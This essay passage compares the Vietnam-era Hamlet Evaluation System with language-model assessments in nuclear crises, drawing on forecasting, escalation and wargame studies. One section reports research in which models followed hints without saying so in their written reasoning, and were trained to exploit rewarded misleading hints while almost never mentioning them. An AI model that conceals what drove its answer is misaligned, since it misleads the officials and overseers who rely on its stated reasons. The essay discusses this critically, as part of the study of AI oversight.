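The original scoring rules survive in NARA's *List of Scanned Documentation* (2023), a bundle of manuals and notes from the US National Archives. A hamlet's scores on 18 indicators added up to a total between 18 and 90. A total of 81 or more was an A, 63 to 80 a B, 45 to 62 a C, 27 to 44 a D, and anything lower an E. These ranges were arbitrary, according to the notes.

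Under these ranges, the hamlet with a D on every security indicator and an A on every development indicator was a B by a single point, with a total of 63. The American command in Vietnam described a B hamlet as one where the enemy could make only desperation raids and no incidents had occurred that month, and a D hamlet as one with terrorism and Viet Cong taxation. A critic with the list of ranges could show that a hamlet might be rated B while its adviser was reporting the conditions of a D hamlet. He could also avoid the problem by using the separate grades for security and development in the monthly reports.

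Knowing the formula was not enough to understand what a grade meant, because many combinations of answers led to the same letter. According to the archive's notes, it was difficult to say concisely what made a hamlet an A or a B. The volume of material was another obstacle. Young cites an estimate that HES produced about 90,000 pages of data and reports a month. The best check was to visit the hamlet, where it was safe to go.

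### Facts from the adviser, a grade from the computer

The 1967 field study that compared advisers' grades with villagers' views also gave the Pentagon a reason to rebuild the system. According to NARA, the study showed that advisers graded by different standards, so a C in one district might have been a B in the next. The revised system, HES-70, asked advisers for facts instead of grades, and a computer turned those facts into grades by applying the same expert criteria everywhere.

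Advisers now chose from fixed answers to a long list of questions. They reported whether any households owned a television, whether the village chief was there at night, and whether the largest guerrilla unit was smaller than a squad or larger than a platoon. An adviser could observe some of these things, but other questions looked factual and required an estimate or a judgment. One was what share of the village's secret Viet Cong organisation friendly intelligence had identified, with options such as 10 to 40 percent. Nobody could answer it without knowing how many members there were. Another was whether government teams had had a negative, neutral or positive effect on how the hamlet was run.

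So the adviser still used his judgement, but in answering the questions instead of assigning the grade. Belcher notes that some of that judgement came from the Vietnamese officials and translators the adviser relied on.

The computer combined the answers using Bayes's theorem, a rule for revising probabilities as evidence comes in. The calculation begins with a probability for each grade. Experts judge how likely a hamlet of each grade would be to produce a given answer. The computer multiplies each grade's probability by that likelihood, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

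$$P(\text{grade} \mid \text{answer}) = \frac{P(\text{answer} \mid \text{grade}) \times P(\text{grade})}{\sum_{g} P(\text{answer} \mid g) \times P(g)}$$

The new probabilities are the starting point for the next answer. In a simplified example with invented figures, all five grades start at 20 percent. The adviser first reports that the enemy sporadically taxes goods on the road, then that the village chief is regularly present day and night.

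| Grade (points) | Start | Chance of "sporadic taxation" | After first answer | Chance of "chief present day and night" | After second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (5) | 20% | 5% | 4% | 90% | 11% |
| B (4) | 20% | 10% | 8% | 80% | 19% |
| C (3) | 20% | 35% | 28% | 50% | 42% |
| D (2) | 20% | 50% | 40% | 20% | 24% |
| E (1) | 20% | 25% | 20% | 5% | 3% |

The average of the points, weighted by these probabilities, is 2.4 after the first answer and 3.1 after the second, which moves the hamlet from a D to a C.

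The real calculation combined 169 questions on security, politics and the economy into one security rating, according to *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (Dell and Querubin, 2017), an economic study of American strategy in Vietnam. According to NARA's notes, the weighting was based on experts' judgements of 19 aspects of pacification.

A formula of this kind makes its assumptions explicit. In an August 1974 memo held by the CIA (1974), a reader of a separate Bayesian experiment on Vietnam praised the method for making analysts deal with every piece of evidence systematically. A specialist can also express a qualitative objection by changing the formula's numbers. She might object that a chief who sleeps safely in a dangerous village has probably come to an arrangement with the Viet Cong. In the table, she could then raise the chance of his being there from 20 to 60 percent for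 a D hamlet and from 5 to 50 percent for an E. The score would drop to 2.5 (2.48 before rounding), just low enough to make the hamlet a D again.

### What the adviser could see

A district adviser would have found it hard to make that argument. He knew the questions because he answered them, and the command issued a handbook for advisers and a 180-page user's guide. The calculation was also documented. ctrlall's *Hamlet Evaluation System (HES)*, an online catalogue of the system's documents, lists separate manuals for programs called "Bayesian Score" and "Bayesian Merge", and an archive list from NARA (2022) includes two oversized boxes of source listings and printouts. But these documents were for people who ran a mainframe. It isn't clear how much of the weighting advisers saw, and few could have reworked 169 answers by hand.

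One advantage of HES-70 was that an adviser who wanted a better grade could no longer simply award it, and he would have had trouble guessing which answers would raise it. Suspicious results still appeared, and Young quotes a 1972 review committee on the "sudden upgrading of long-term enemy strongholds". But the change also took away an honest adviser's means of dissent. Under the original system, if he thought a hamlet was worse than it looked, he could lower its grade himself and put up with the cables from Saigon.

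According to Dell and Querubin, the computer calculated each hamlet's score on a continuous scale from 1 to 5, but even the people who used the scores saw them only after they were rounded to whole numbers. Air Force planners used hamlet security as one factor in allocating weekly bombing missions. They couldn't tell that a hamlet at 2.49, which printed as a 2, was nearly identical to one at 2.51, which printed as a 3. Hamlets just below a cutoff were significantly more likely to be bombed than those just above it. The economists found no such effects during a 1969 pilot, when the computer calculated scores but nobody distributed them.

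The bombing made security worse. Going from no strikes to the average level raised the chance that a village had a Viet Cong guerrilla squad by 27 percentage points, against an average of 38 percent. The damage to security then lowered the next quarter's score, which made further bombing more likely. A score difference of two hundredths of a point therefore affected where the bombs fell, though it was too small to justify any such decision.

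Dell and Querubin could show this nearly fifty years later because they could recover what the rounding had hidden. Some officials at the time also made good use of the stored answers. NARA describes a task force that took ten of them and built its own classification, with categories in which a Viet Cong presence ruled out a finding of government control, so good schools could not offset danger. In January 1971 the Pentagon also changed its scoring to give more weight to political factors such as terrorism. People who worked near the computer could therefore inspect HES-70, but the advisers who supplied its data largely could not.

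### Why a language model has no such formula

A language model is also a calculation. It contains a very large number of numerical settings, called weights, and an engineer with all of them can rerun the model and recover the probability of each next fragment of text. But she can't look up how much an assessment depends on whether a chief sleeps in his village. HES-70 had a figure for this, which someone who knew villages could dispute. A single weight in a language model is not normally a claim about anything, because training adjusts the weights together to improve the text the model produces. Researchers can identify some concepts inside models, but they are far from being able to give a staff officer a list of the considerations behind one assessment. Many developers also keep their weights secret.

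Officials can ask the model for its reasons. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025), written mostly by researchers at the AI developer Anthropic, tests how far such reasons can be trusted. The two models tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1, write out their reasoning before they answer. Each received multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A, or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude's written reasoning mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time on average, and R1's 39 percent.

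The researchers also trained a model in six artificial settings where following a misleading hint earned a reward. The model learned to exploit the hints in more than 99 percent of cases, but in five of the six settings it mentioned them less than 2 percent of the time. Written reasoning that left out a hint also tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged it. This is a problem because readers become more confident as explanations get longer.

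In a crisis, the hint could be a line in the request saying that the admiral thinks the launchers are preparing to fire. The model might adopt the admiral's view and justify it with three paragraphs on the rival's doctrine. A critic could refute all three paragraphs without addressing the line that produced the conclusion.

Both models left out the hint at least 60 percent of the time in cases where the researchers knew it had changed the answer, so an official shouldn't treat a model's explanation as the equivalent of the worksheet. People also misreport their reasons, though, and the experiment doesn't show that a model's stated reasoning is usually false. Following a hint takes no reasoning, whereas a model working through a hard problem may have to write down the steps to solve it. Both models also date from early 2025.

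### Asking the same question again

Even when researchers can't read a model's reasons from its weights, they can change one thing in a request and check whether the answer changes. Shrivastava and colleagues did this in 2024 with a simulated military crisis. They let five models answer freely and measured how much the recommendations differed in meaning. The advice changed when they repeated a request and when they reworded it without altering its meaning. For most of the models, rewording could have a larger effect than the random variation built into how models choose their words.

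*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington and the company Scale AI, is the newer and much larger test. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers turned these into 9,514 requests by putting different countries in the decision-maker's role and adding sentences to the text. Eight models answered each request five times, giving about 380,000 responses. For escalation, the models had five options, ranging from doing nothing through conventional threats and force to a nuclear threat and nuclear use.

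All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation requests. Agreement was 25 percent for DeepSeek's model and 72 percent for Google's Gemini. On 24 percent of the requests, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Nearly all the nuclear answers were threats, and actual nuclear use was below 2 percent of responses for every model.

The researchers also told the models that the state's survival was in danger and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible. This raised the share of nuclear answers by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek's model and by about 4 points for two others, with no significant change for the remaining five. Changing the country had a larger effect, as the nuclear share across all models was 31 percent when North Korea was deciding and 10 percent when the United States was.

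These last two results are less damning than the disagreement between identical runs. A threat to a state's survival is new information, so a sensible adviser might well respond to it. Jensen and colleagues accept that different advice for different countries may be strategically appropriate. The multiple-choice format left out options such as private signalling or asking for more information. Nobody gave the scenarios to human experts for comparison, and newer models have since succeeded the ones tested.

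In the study, the models had to give a short rationale with every answer. On about a quarter of the escalation requests, one model could therefore give a rationale for a nuclear option on one run and for a non-nuclear option on another. A leader who sees only one run would not know that the other answer was nearly as likely.

HES-70 always produced the same grade from the same answers. Its inconsistency came from the advisers, who could describe similar hamlets differently. This was hard to measure because nobody could make an adviser forget a hamlet and assess it afresh five times, or change the country in his report to see whether his opinion changed. Staff can run both tests on a language model in an afternoon, so they can learn a good deal about how it behaves, though not why it behaves that way.

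### Three things a leader may be unable to see

A leader may be unable to see how the model works, what evidence it used, or even that anyone used AI. These problems need different remedies.

Better documentation won't do much to explain how the model works, so officials have to rely on tests of its behaviour. The evidence is easier to document, because a staff can record which documents it gave the model and any searches the model ran. This record shows what was available, but the model may cite a document that did not affect its conclusion, and part of any answer comes from training text that no citation covers. To check whether a report affected the answer, the staff can compare answers with and without it, but it needs several runs of each because answers vary even when the inputs are the same. HES also left gaps in the evidence, since a form that recorded how many households owned radios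 did not show whether the adviser had counted them or taken an official's word for it.

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) focuses mainly on the third kind of ignorance. Jack Shanahan is a retired Air Force lieutenant general who led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states as having said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Shanahan welcomes such statements but thinks they miss a harder problem, which is the information that reaches those humans.

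His argument starts from the number of systems involved. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate systems for nuclear command, control and communications, and many more sensors, intelligence networks and conventional weapons feed into them or could do so. In 2025 he saw no evidence that any nuclear state meant to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems, but he thought AI would almost certainly spread through the surrounding systems. If a language model helps a conventional planning staff define a problem, it may influence an assessment that another staff then uses in a nuclear plan. The decision-makers may not know that AI was involved, and in a real crisis they may have no time to ask.

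A model's error could also seem to be confirmed. If two offices use the same mistaken summary of some intercepts in their reports, a leader who reads both will think that two sources agree.

Shanahan wants leaders to require explicit disclosure whenever generative AI contributes to an assessment that supports nuclear options. He argues from how systems connect, and does not document a case in which hidden AI shaped a nuclear decision. If the accounts are right, the mistaken report about a Chinese ship a year later followed the route he described, though in a conventional operation. Disclosure will become less useful once most staffs use AI for something, because an "AI-assisted" label will be on nearly everything and readers will stop noticing it. A useful label would distinguish using a model to correct grammar from using one to identify the cargo, and it would have to stay with the finding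 when somebody copied it into the next document.

### Who becomes suspicious, and who is left without an argument

Opacity could reduce unearned authority by making people wary. In the Carnegie Endowment's Taiwan simulation, the experts wanted to know how the system worked, which is some evidence that opacity has this effect, at least on experienced people who know they are dealing with AI. But that was a single exercise, and its participants were the sort of people who ask such questions. The benefit disappears when people don't know that AI was used, and the thin evidence on those cases points towards more unearned authority than HES had.

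Opacity is mostly a handicap for someone who disagrees with an assessment, as the history of HES suggests. Critics of HES could argue that development scores were hiding danger or that terrorism deserved more weight, and officials with access to the data could build a measure that corrected the problem. A specialist who thinks a language model has given too little weight to a general's quarrel with his president has no comparable number to correct. She can dispute the reasons in the text, but these may not be what produced the answer.

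A regional specialist with access to the model can at least run the request again. If she showed that it recommended a nuclear threat in two runs out of five, she would have a strong objection, one that no adviser in Vietnam could have made about a colleague. But this would only show that the model was unreliable, and the meeting might discard the assessment without becoming any more interested in the general. A specialist outside the staff that runs the model may not be able to repeat the request, because she receives the finished paragraphs without it. Her position is much like that of the district adviser under HES-70, who could see the questions and the grade but had little chance of disputing how the answers were turned into the grade.

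## Whether the authority is earned by results

People rely on many sources without understanding how they work. Few farmers could explain a weather model, but they know roughly how often its rain forecasts are right. An official who can't inspect a language model could trust it for the same reason if it had a track record on questions like hers. She could also use that record to see how much of the model's authority is unearned.

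### How reliable are the officials?

The usual alternative to an AI assessment is a human one. In 2025, Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, published the largest public test of such judgements, *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*. He surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners who were attending four advanced military colleges. They made 63,130 judgements about how likely various statements were to be true, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

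Friedman was mainly testing the officials' calibration, which is how closely their stated confidence matches how often the statements prove true. A single case can't show whether "90 percent" was a good estimate, since a statement correctly rated at 90 percent still has a one in ten chance of being false. But if an official rates a hundred statements at 90 percent, about ninety should be true. About 57 percent of the statements that Friedman's officials rated at 90 percent were true, as were 32 percent of those they rated at only 10 percent.

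He also calculated Brier scores, which average the squared gap between each probability and the outcome, counting a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0. A perfect score is 0, and answering 50 percent every time earns 0.25. An official who says 90 percent adds 0.01 when she is right and 0.81 when she is wrong. If she is right 57 percent of the time, her average is

$$0.57 \times 0.01 + 0.43 \times 0.81 \approx 0.35$$

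If she had said 57 percent each time, she would have scored about 0.25 with the same knowledge. The officials averaged 0.280, and 68 percent of them scored worse than they would have by answering 50 percent to every question.

The officials had some relevant knowledge, since the statements they rated as likelier were true more often. But their overconfidence roughly cancelled out the benefit of that knowledge, and 96 percent of them would have scored better by being less certain about every answer. Spending about two minutes reading about earlier participants' overconfidence partly corrected the problem. Officials who did so averaged 0.274, against 0.291 for those who didn't (lower is better).

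The wording of a question can also bias the estimate. Friedman asked some officials for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others for the chance of the reverse. The two average answers should add up to 100 percent, but across 280 questions of this kind they added up to 110. People apparently find it easier to think of reasons why a statement is true than why it is false. A staff that asks whether the launchers are preparing to fire could therefore get a higher figure for an attack than a staff that asks whether their movement is defensive.

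The survey measured quick intuitions, mostly about current facts. Officials were, if anything, more overconfident on the forecasts it included, but analysts who work on a question for weeks may do better. Friedman cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian government analysts of the Middle East, which found that the analysts were underconfident. An intelligence office that scores its own forecasts can therefore earn authority. Most offices don't score theirs, and an official's or a dissenter's authority can be as unearned as a machine's. When officials in the survey called a statement "almost certain", it was true 68 percent of the time, so a specialist who is almost certain about a foreign general should also expect questions about her record.

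### AI forecasters on ordinary questions

In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, still had a modest lead over the best language model. In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus projected that AI would overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027.

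Some of the gap closed sooner. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's benchmark. Systems on ForecastBench estimate the probabilities of events that haven't happened yet, so, as the research group Epoch AI points out, they can't have memorised the answers. Some questions come from databases, including one of armed conflicts. Others come from prediction platforms and more often concern one-off events. On the platform questions, a system built by the company Cassi AI became the first to rank above the superforecasters' median.

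On 5 September, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants. Other AI systems came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The article adds that the human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best, and that the contest covers only four months.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim of parity. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' work, but its objections are specific. The institute last collected human forecasts in 2024, from individuals working largely alone, whereas superforecasters normally discuss and revise their forecasts. The institute admits that its comparison grows less reliable with time, and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written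 by a forecaster who works with an AI company, likens the tournament successes to exhibition results but concludes that AI is now close to human performance.

Good Judgment also objects that nobody has explored whether the top systems forecast independently or mostly repeat prediction-market prices, and this objection matters more in a crisis. The institute had earlier found that one model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it had received along with the questions. Copying a market price is a sensible way to answer a public question, because the price pools many people's views. But there is no market price to copy for how a rival would respond to a naval deployment that only the cabinet knows about.

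The forecasting records also come from particular systems. Cassi's system generates sub-questions, searches for recent documents and combines forecasts from several models. Scott Alexander, who writes about forecasting and AI, estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that general-purpose models are about six months behind the specialised ones. An officer who types a question into a general chatbot on a classified network can't assume it will match Cassi's results, especially if it has no access to current news.

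Even with these reservations, a good AI forecaster has probably earned about as much authority as a good human one on short-range questions about public events, and a government would be foolish to ignore that record. But the launcher crisis involves other kinds of questions.

### Questions that begin with "if"

A leader in a crisis needs to know what would follow from each choice. That calls for answers to conditional questions, such as "If we send ships, will they attack?", as well as ordinary forecasting questions like "Will they attack this month?" Alexander reports that, about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. This is a second-hand account of older models. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters on conditional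 questions.

Conditional forecasts also build up a track record slowly, because a staff can check only the forecast for the option the leader chooses. The staff may ask a model about five options, but if the leader keeps the ships in port, nobody learns what would have happened had she sent them.

An accurate conditional forecast can still mislead her about the effect of her choice. In this invented history of 100 crises, governments usually sent ships when the rival already looked hostile:

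| Decision | Rival already hostile? | Crises | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ships sent | Yes | 40 | 20 |
| Ships sent | No | 10 | 1 |
| Ships kept back | Yes | 10 | 5 |
| Ships kept back | No | 40 | 4 |

The rival attacked in 21 of the 50 crises in which the government sent ships (42 percent) and in 9 of the other 50 (18 percent). A forecaster who knew only that a government had sent ships would be right to put the chance of attack at 42 percent. But sending ships didn't change that chance, because hostile rivals attacked half the time and the others a tenth of the time, whatever the government did. The attack rate was higher when ships went because governments sent them more often against hostile rivals, so a leader would be wrong to read the 42 percent as a warning against sending ships.

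Researchers can sometimes separate the two, as the economists did for American bombing by comparing hamlets on either side of an HES-70 cutoff. A crisis provides no such comparison. Alexander describes one possible substitute: asking an AI system for forecasts under many combinations of background conditions, then comparing those that differ only in the leader's decision. The institute is testing models with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position and change one move. Good results would show that a model can reason about causes in the game, but would be much weaker evidence of how a real government behaves.

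Models' forecasts of an action's effects are even less reliable when the action is new. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026) tested how well models forecast the effect of an intervention on simulated data series. They did well when the intervention repeated past values, but much worse when it went beyond the range of those values. The result may not carry over to governments, but leaders in a crisis often consider steps that nobody has tried against that rival before.

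### Rare events and false alarms

Imagine a model that reads satellite and signals reports and gives a warning when it detects preparations for an attack. It catches 90 percent of real preparations and wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless cases. One case in a hundred is real. Over 10,000 cases, the results would be:

| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real preparations | 90 | 10 | 100 |
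| Harmless activity | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 warnings are correct, or about 15 percent. Harmless cases are so common that the 5 percent wrongly flagged far outnumber the real preparations.

The same model is right in 9,495 of the 10,000 cases, or about 95 percent, but a system that never gave a warning would be right in 99 percent. A leader can learn very little from overall accuracy about how to respond to a warning. A warning is still useful, because it means the chance of a real attack is 15 percent rather than 1 percent. That would justify checking with another satellite, but not striking first.

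The 15 percent also depends on how common real preparations are. If a fifth of the cases were real, as they might be late in a serious crisis, the same model's warnings would be right 82 percent of the time. Nobody can look up how likely this rival is to be preparing an attack this week, so two officials could agree completely about the model's quality and still disagree widely about how likely its warning is to be right. A regional specialist could make a large difference, even if she knows nothing about satellites, because she may have good reasons to think this government is more or less likely than most to attack.

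*The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) shows the same problem with data from real conflicts. Five of its 120 cases from Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland were escalations. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, never predicted an escalation, so it was right in 96 percent of the cases but missed all five, including the one in Israel in October 2023. A simple statistical model that did not use the country's name predicted all five, but its published score implies that 17 of its 22 warnings were false alarms.

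Current language models may well do better, but proving it would take a long time. A model that caught all five escalations might have been lucky, and a government can't wait for fifty more. Better general performance doesn't guarantee better crisis assessments. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), by researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute and the University of California, Berkeley, tested forecasts of processes that grow ever faster and may suddenly change course, such as epidemics and hyperinflation. More capable models extrapolated the growth too aggressively and set the top of their range too high. The problem disappeared when the researchers scored the same forecasts only on whether a figure would pass a single threshold. Military escalation may not behave like an epidemic, but the result means that benchmark scores can improve steadily while forecasts of extreme outcomes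 get worse.

### Judgements that nobody can mark

Besides the shortage of answers to check AI assessments against, some questions may have no answer at all. In *From Reliability to Fit*, a commentary for the US Army War College, Pfaff (2026) accepts that armies can test how reliably AI identifies enemy vehicles, since somebody can verify what the vehicle was. He thinks this approach works badly for plans, predictions and assessments of enemy intent, whose truth nobody can know in advance and which "may remain contestable even after the fact". Even the outcome may not show whether a plan was good, since the best one available may fail and one based on a spurious correlation may succeed.

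Pfaff borrows a distinction from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. A puzzle has a right answer that more data can help find, while a mystery has no objectively correct solution. The contents of the Chinese ship in the 2026 incident were a puzzle, but the reason for moving the launchers is closer to a mystery. If the launchers return to their garrisons after a week, the assessment that their movement was "probably defensive" may have been correct, or the rival may have meant to fire and then lost its nerve. Its leaders may also have disagreed with one another or not yet made up their minds, in which case even all their papers wouldn't show what "the rival" intended.

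He proposes instead to judge the whole arrangement of people and machines by its "fit", meaning whether it helps commanders understand their situation and adapt over repeated decisions. He remarks that predators don't have to catch all the prey they chase. This standard may suit a long campaign, in which a staff can learn from its mistakes, but it suits a nuclear crisis less well, because there may be only a handful of decisions and one mistake could be irreparable.

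A staff can, however, separate some puzzles, which have checkable answers, from the mystery of the rival's intentions. It could ask the model whether the launchers will be back in garrison within ten days, or whether the rival will recall its ambassador, and record how often the model is right. Over several crises, this record would be much closer to what the leader needs than a tournament result. The staff would have to avoid treating correct answers as proof that the model's account of the rival's intentions is correct, because the model could be right about ten launcher movements and completely wrong about the reasons for them.

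### Crises played out by language models

Because real crises are rare, researchers have tested language models in simulated ones. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne assigned them point values of up to 1,000, but the models didn't see these values.

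In 95 percent of the games, both sides went at least as far as nuclear signalling, which includes alerts and demonstrations. Use of tactical nuclear weapons was less frequent but still common, with each model reaching that level in between 64 and 86 percent of its games. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times, twice because a random accident built into the game made the chosen action more severe. They never chose any of the eight concessions on offer, even when they were losing.

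These choices show how models play heads of state. The models' predictions are more relevant to the different job of advising one, since a leader's staff might well ask a model what the other side will do next. In games without a deadline, the average prediction error ranged from 85 points for Claude to 149 for Gemini, on a scale where tactical nuclear use began at 450. Payne considers the models generally accurate in these games.

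The AI assessments could fail badly in games with a deadline. GPT-5.2, which had been restrained when it had unlimited time, became far more aggressive as defeat approached. On the last turn of one game, Gemini predicted a conventional attack, citing GPT-5.2's pattern of threatening more than it carried out, but GPT-5.2 chose an extensive nuclear campaign. In another game, Gemini noted that its opponent's repeated false alarms might conceal a real strike, but still predicted only a threat.

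The models' predictions were accurate while the opponent behaved as before and failed when it changed, which is when a leader most needs a good prediction. Payne says human analysts make the same mistake. The experiment can't show how often a model would make it about a human government, because every opponent was another language model. It also can't fully separate the effect of deadlines from the effects of other features of the scenarios that had them.

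The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark, discussed earlier, is closer to real advice because Jensen and colleagues had models recommend a course of action to a state instead of playing its leader. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 to 23 percent across models. The benchmark has no correct answers, so it measures what models tend to recommend but can't show whether the advice is good. Gemini was the most consistent model on these questions, so a leader who took consistency for reliability would have trusted it most, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent of its answers.

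GPT-5.2, which was tested in both studies, reached tactical nuclear use in 64 percent of Payne's games but recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 percent of its answers on the benchmark. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the scenarios differed and a game gives a model many chances to use nuclear weapons, while a benchmark question gives it one. Still, the gap is a good reason not to predict a model's advice from how it behaves when playing a leader. The benchmark's fixed options may also make the advice starker than it would be in prose. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of the questions, the models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers. Across all the topics, the alternatives they proposed tended to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them.

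Some researchers think the alarm about escalation is overdone. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran an earlier wargame in which copies of one model lead eight nations for 14 days, choosing from 27 actions. They used a small model with little safety training and ran each condition ten times. Lowering the temperature (which controls how randomly the model chooses words) from 1 to 0.01 cut the average escalation score by 48 percent. Instructing the model to write down its thoughts about de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57 percent, and nuclear actions disappeared. Asking it to balance its objectives against the risk of unwanted reactions cut the score by 28 percent, and giving it a short summary of research on escalation cut it by only 8 percent.

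Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results show that escalation in these games isn't a fixed property of the model. But they also make the model's choices look less like a judgement about the situation, because adding fewer than 50 words to a request of about 1,800 could more than halve the escalation score. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), which changed only the language of the request, Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often in Japanese than in English. Less escalation isn't always better advice. If the rival would treat restraint as permission to attack, an instruction to de-escalate would make the advice worse but improve the escalation score. Elbaum and Panter acknowledge that their game doesn't measure whether nations achieved their other goals.

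Jensen and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that compared models with national security experts in a wargame between the United States and China, without nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts. Even this comparison can't show whether the models chose well, because nobody knows which choices would have worked.

### What a good record would justify

A good general forecasting record would justify trusting a model on questions like those in the record, some of which come up in a crisis, such as whether a parliament will approve a mobilisation this month. It would also justify consulting the model early and rechecking any belief that its forecast contradicts. It wouldn't justify much confidence in "if we send the ships, they will back down", because that judgement is conditional and concerns a rare situation, and the leader may never find out whether it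 was true. So if she sends the ships because the model did well in forecasting tournaments, most of the authority she gives it is unearned.

The Vietnam indicators had far less evidence behind them. Few people could check a body count, and the 1967 field study of the Hamlet Evaluation System (HES) did not settle whether its grades predicted anything. Officials could have used the monthly reports to find out what share of the hamlets graded B in January had been attacked by June, and whether the share was higher for those graded D. If it was, the grades would have had some authority as predictions of where the Viet Cong would strike next.

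AI forecasters are better tested than HES was, and this could make their unearned authority harder to challenge. In 1968 a sceptic could object that nobody had shown what the HES percentage predicted. Someone who doubts an AI assessment now may be told that AI systems match superforecasters, which is roughly true but mostly irrelevant to their doubt. A long run of correct answers could also encourage automation bias.

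The regional specialist probably has no calibration score. She may have made only a dozen important judgements about one country in her career, too few to calculate one. If the people at the meeting give weight only to advisers with measured records, they will discount her much as McNamara, in the story, discounted Lansdale's x factor. The chair could instead ask what record each adviser has on this kind of question. The model would have little more of a record than she does, so the meeting's participants would have to consider the reasons each gives.

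## An adviser that answers questions

An official in 1967 who wanted to know the assumptions behind a body count, or the arguments against it, had to ask someone, often a person with a reason to defend the figure. Officials can ask a language model the same questions about its assessment as often as they like. This may be the best reason to expect AI assessments to be safer than the Vietnam indicators.

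### What a leader can ask for

If the leader in the launcher crisis reads that the movement is "probably defensive", she can ask the AI what else would explain the same imagery, which assumption matters most, and what missing evidence would change the judgement. She can also ask for the strongest argument against it, or how her own navy's preparations look to the rival. Human analysts can answer these questions too, but they need longer, and a junior analyst may hesitate to tell a general that his favourite theory is flawed.

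Questioning a model could help a leader even if the model is often wrong. If she accepts a forecast, she depends on the model's reliability, which nobody has established for questions like hers. If she asks for other explanations, she depends on it only to suggest something her staff missed, and the staff can then check the suggestion against the imagery. Even if only one suggestion in ten is useful, asking might be worth the time. Questioning could also reduce unearned authority by showing how much the first answer depended on its assumptions, and reduce crowding out by raising a possibility that nobody in the room had mentioned.

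Marcus Holmes and Nicholas Wheeler (2024) apply this idea to nuclear crises in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Crisis Decision Making*. They see AI as a complement to human judgement and think its "detached and unemotional analysis" could help frightened leaders understand an adversary and find room for restraint. In *The Security Dilemma* (2008), Wheeler and Ken Booth had already described a "security dilemma sensibility", the ability to see that the other side may be acting out of fear and that one's own actions may be causing it.

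McNamara came to a similar view. His first lesson in the documentary *The Fog of War* (2003) is to empathise with the enemy. His example is Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow who knew Khrushchev and advised President Kennedy during the Cuban missile crisis. Thompson thought Khrushchev would withdraw the missiles if he could tell his side that he had saved Cuba from invasion. McNamara says the Americans didn't know their opponents in Vietnam well enough to empathise with them. If he is right, an adviser that could describe Hanoi's view on request would have supplied something the indicators didn't.

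It is unclear whether a language model could do Thompson's job. He had spent time with Khrushchev, while a model draws on what people have written about a foreign leader. A model can describe the rival's fears without emotion and still be wrong, or repeat the slant of its training text. The proposal is strongest when nobody in the room would otherwise consider the rival's view.

### Experiments with questions and debate

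Some experiments support the hope that people judge better when they can question an expert or hear experts argue. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi, Rein and colleagues asked people to judge answers to hard questions about a text they hadn't read. In one condition, the judge talked with a single expert who had read the text and argued for an assigned answer, which was right half the time. In the other, two experts argued for opposing answers. Judges chose correctly 74 percent of the time with one expert and 84 percent with two.

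The experts in the main comparison were human. When the researchers compared them with less skilled AI debaters, they found signs that greater skill made debates more informative but a single expert more misleading. About half of the judges' errors with a single human expert happened because the expert had obscured the relevant evidence.

Khan, Hughes, Valentine and colleagues (2024) used language models as the experts in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. People who judged the debates were right 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for people who had neither the text nor a debate.

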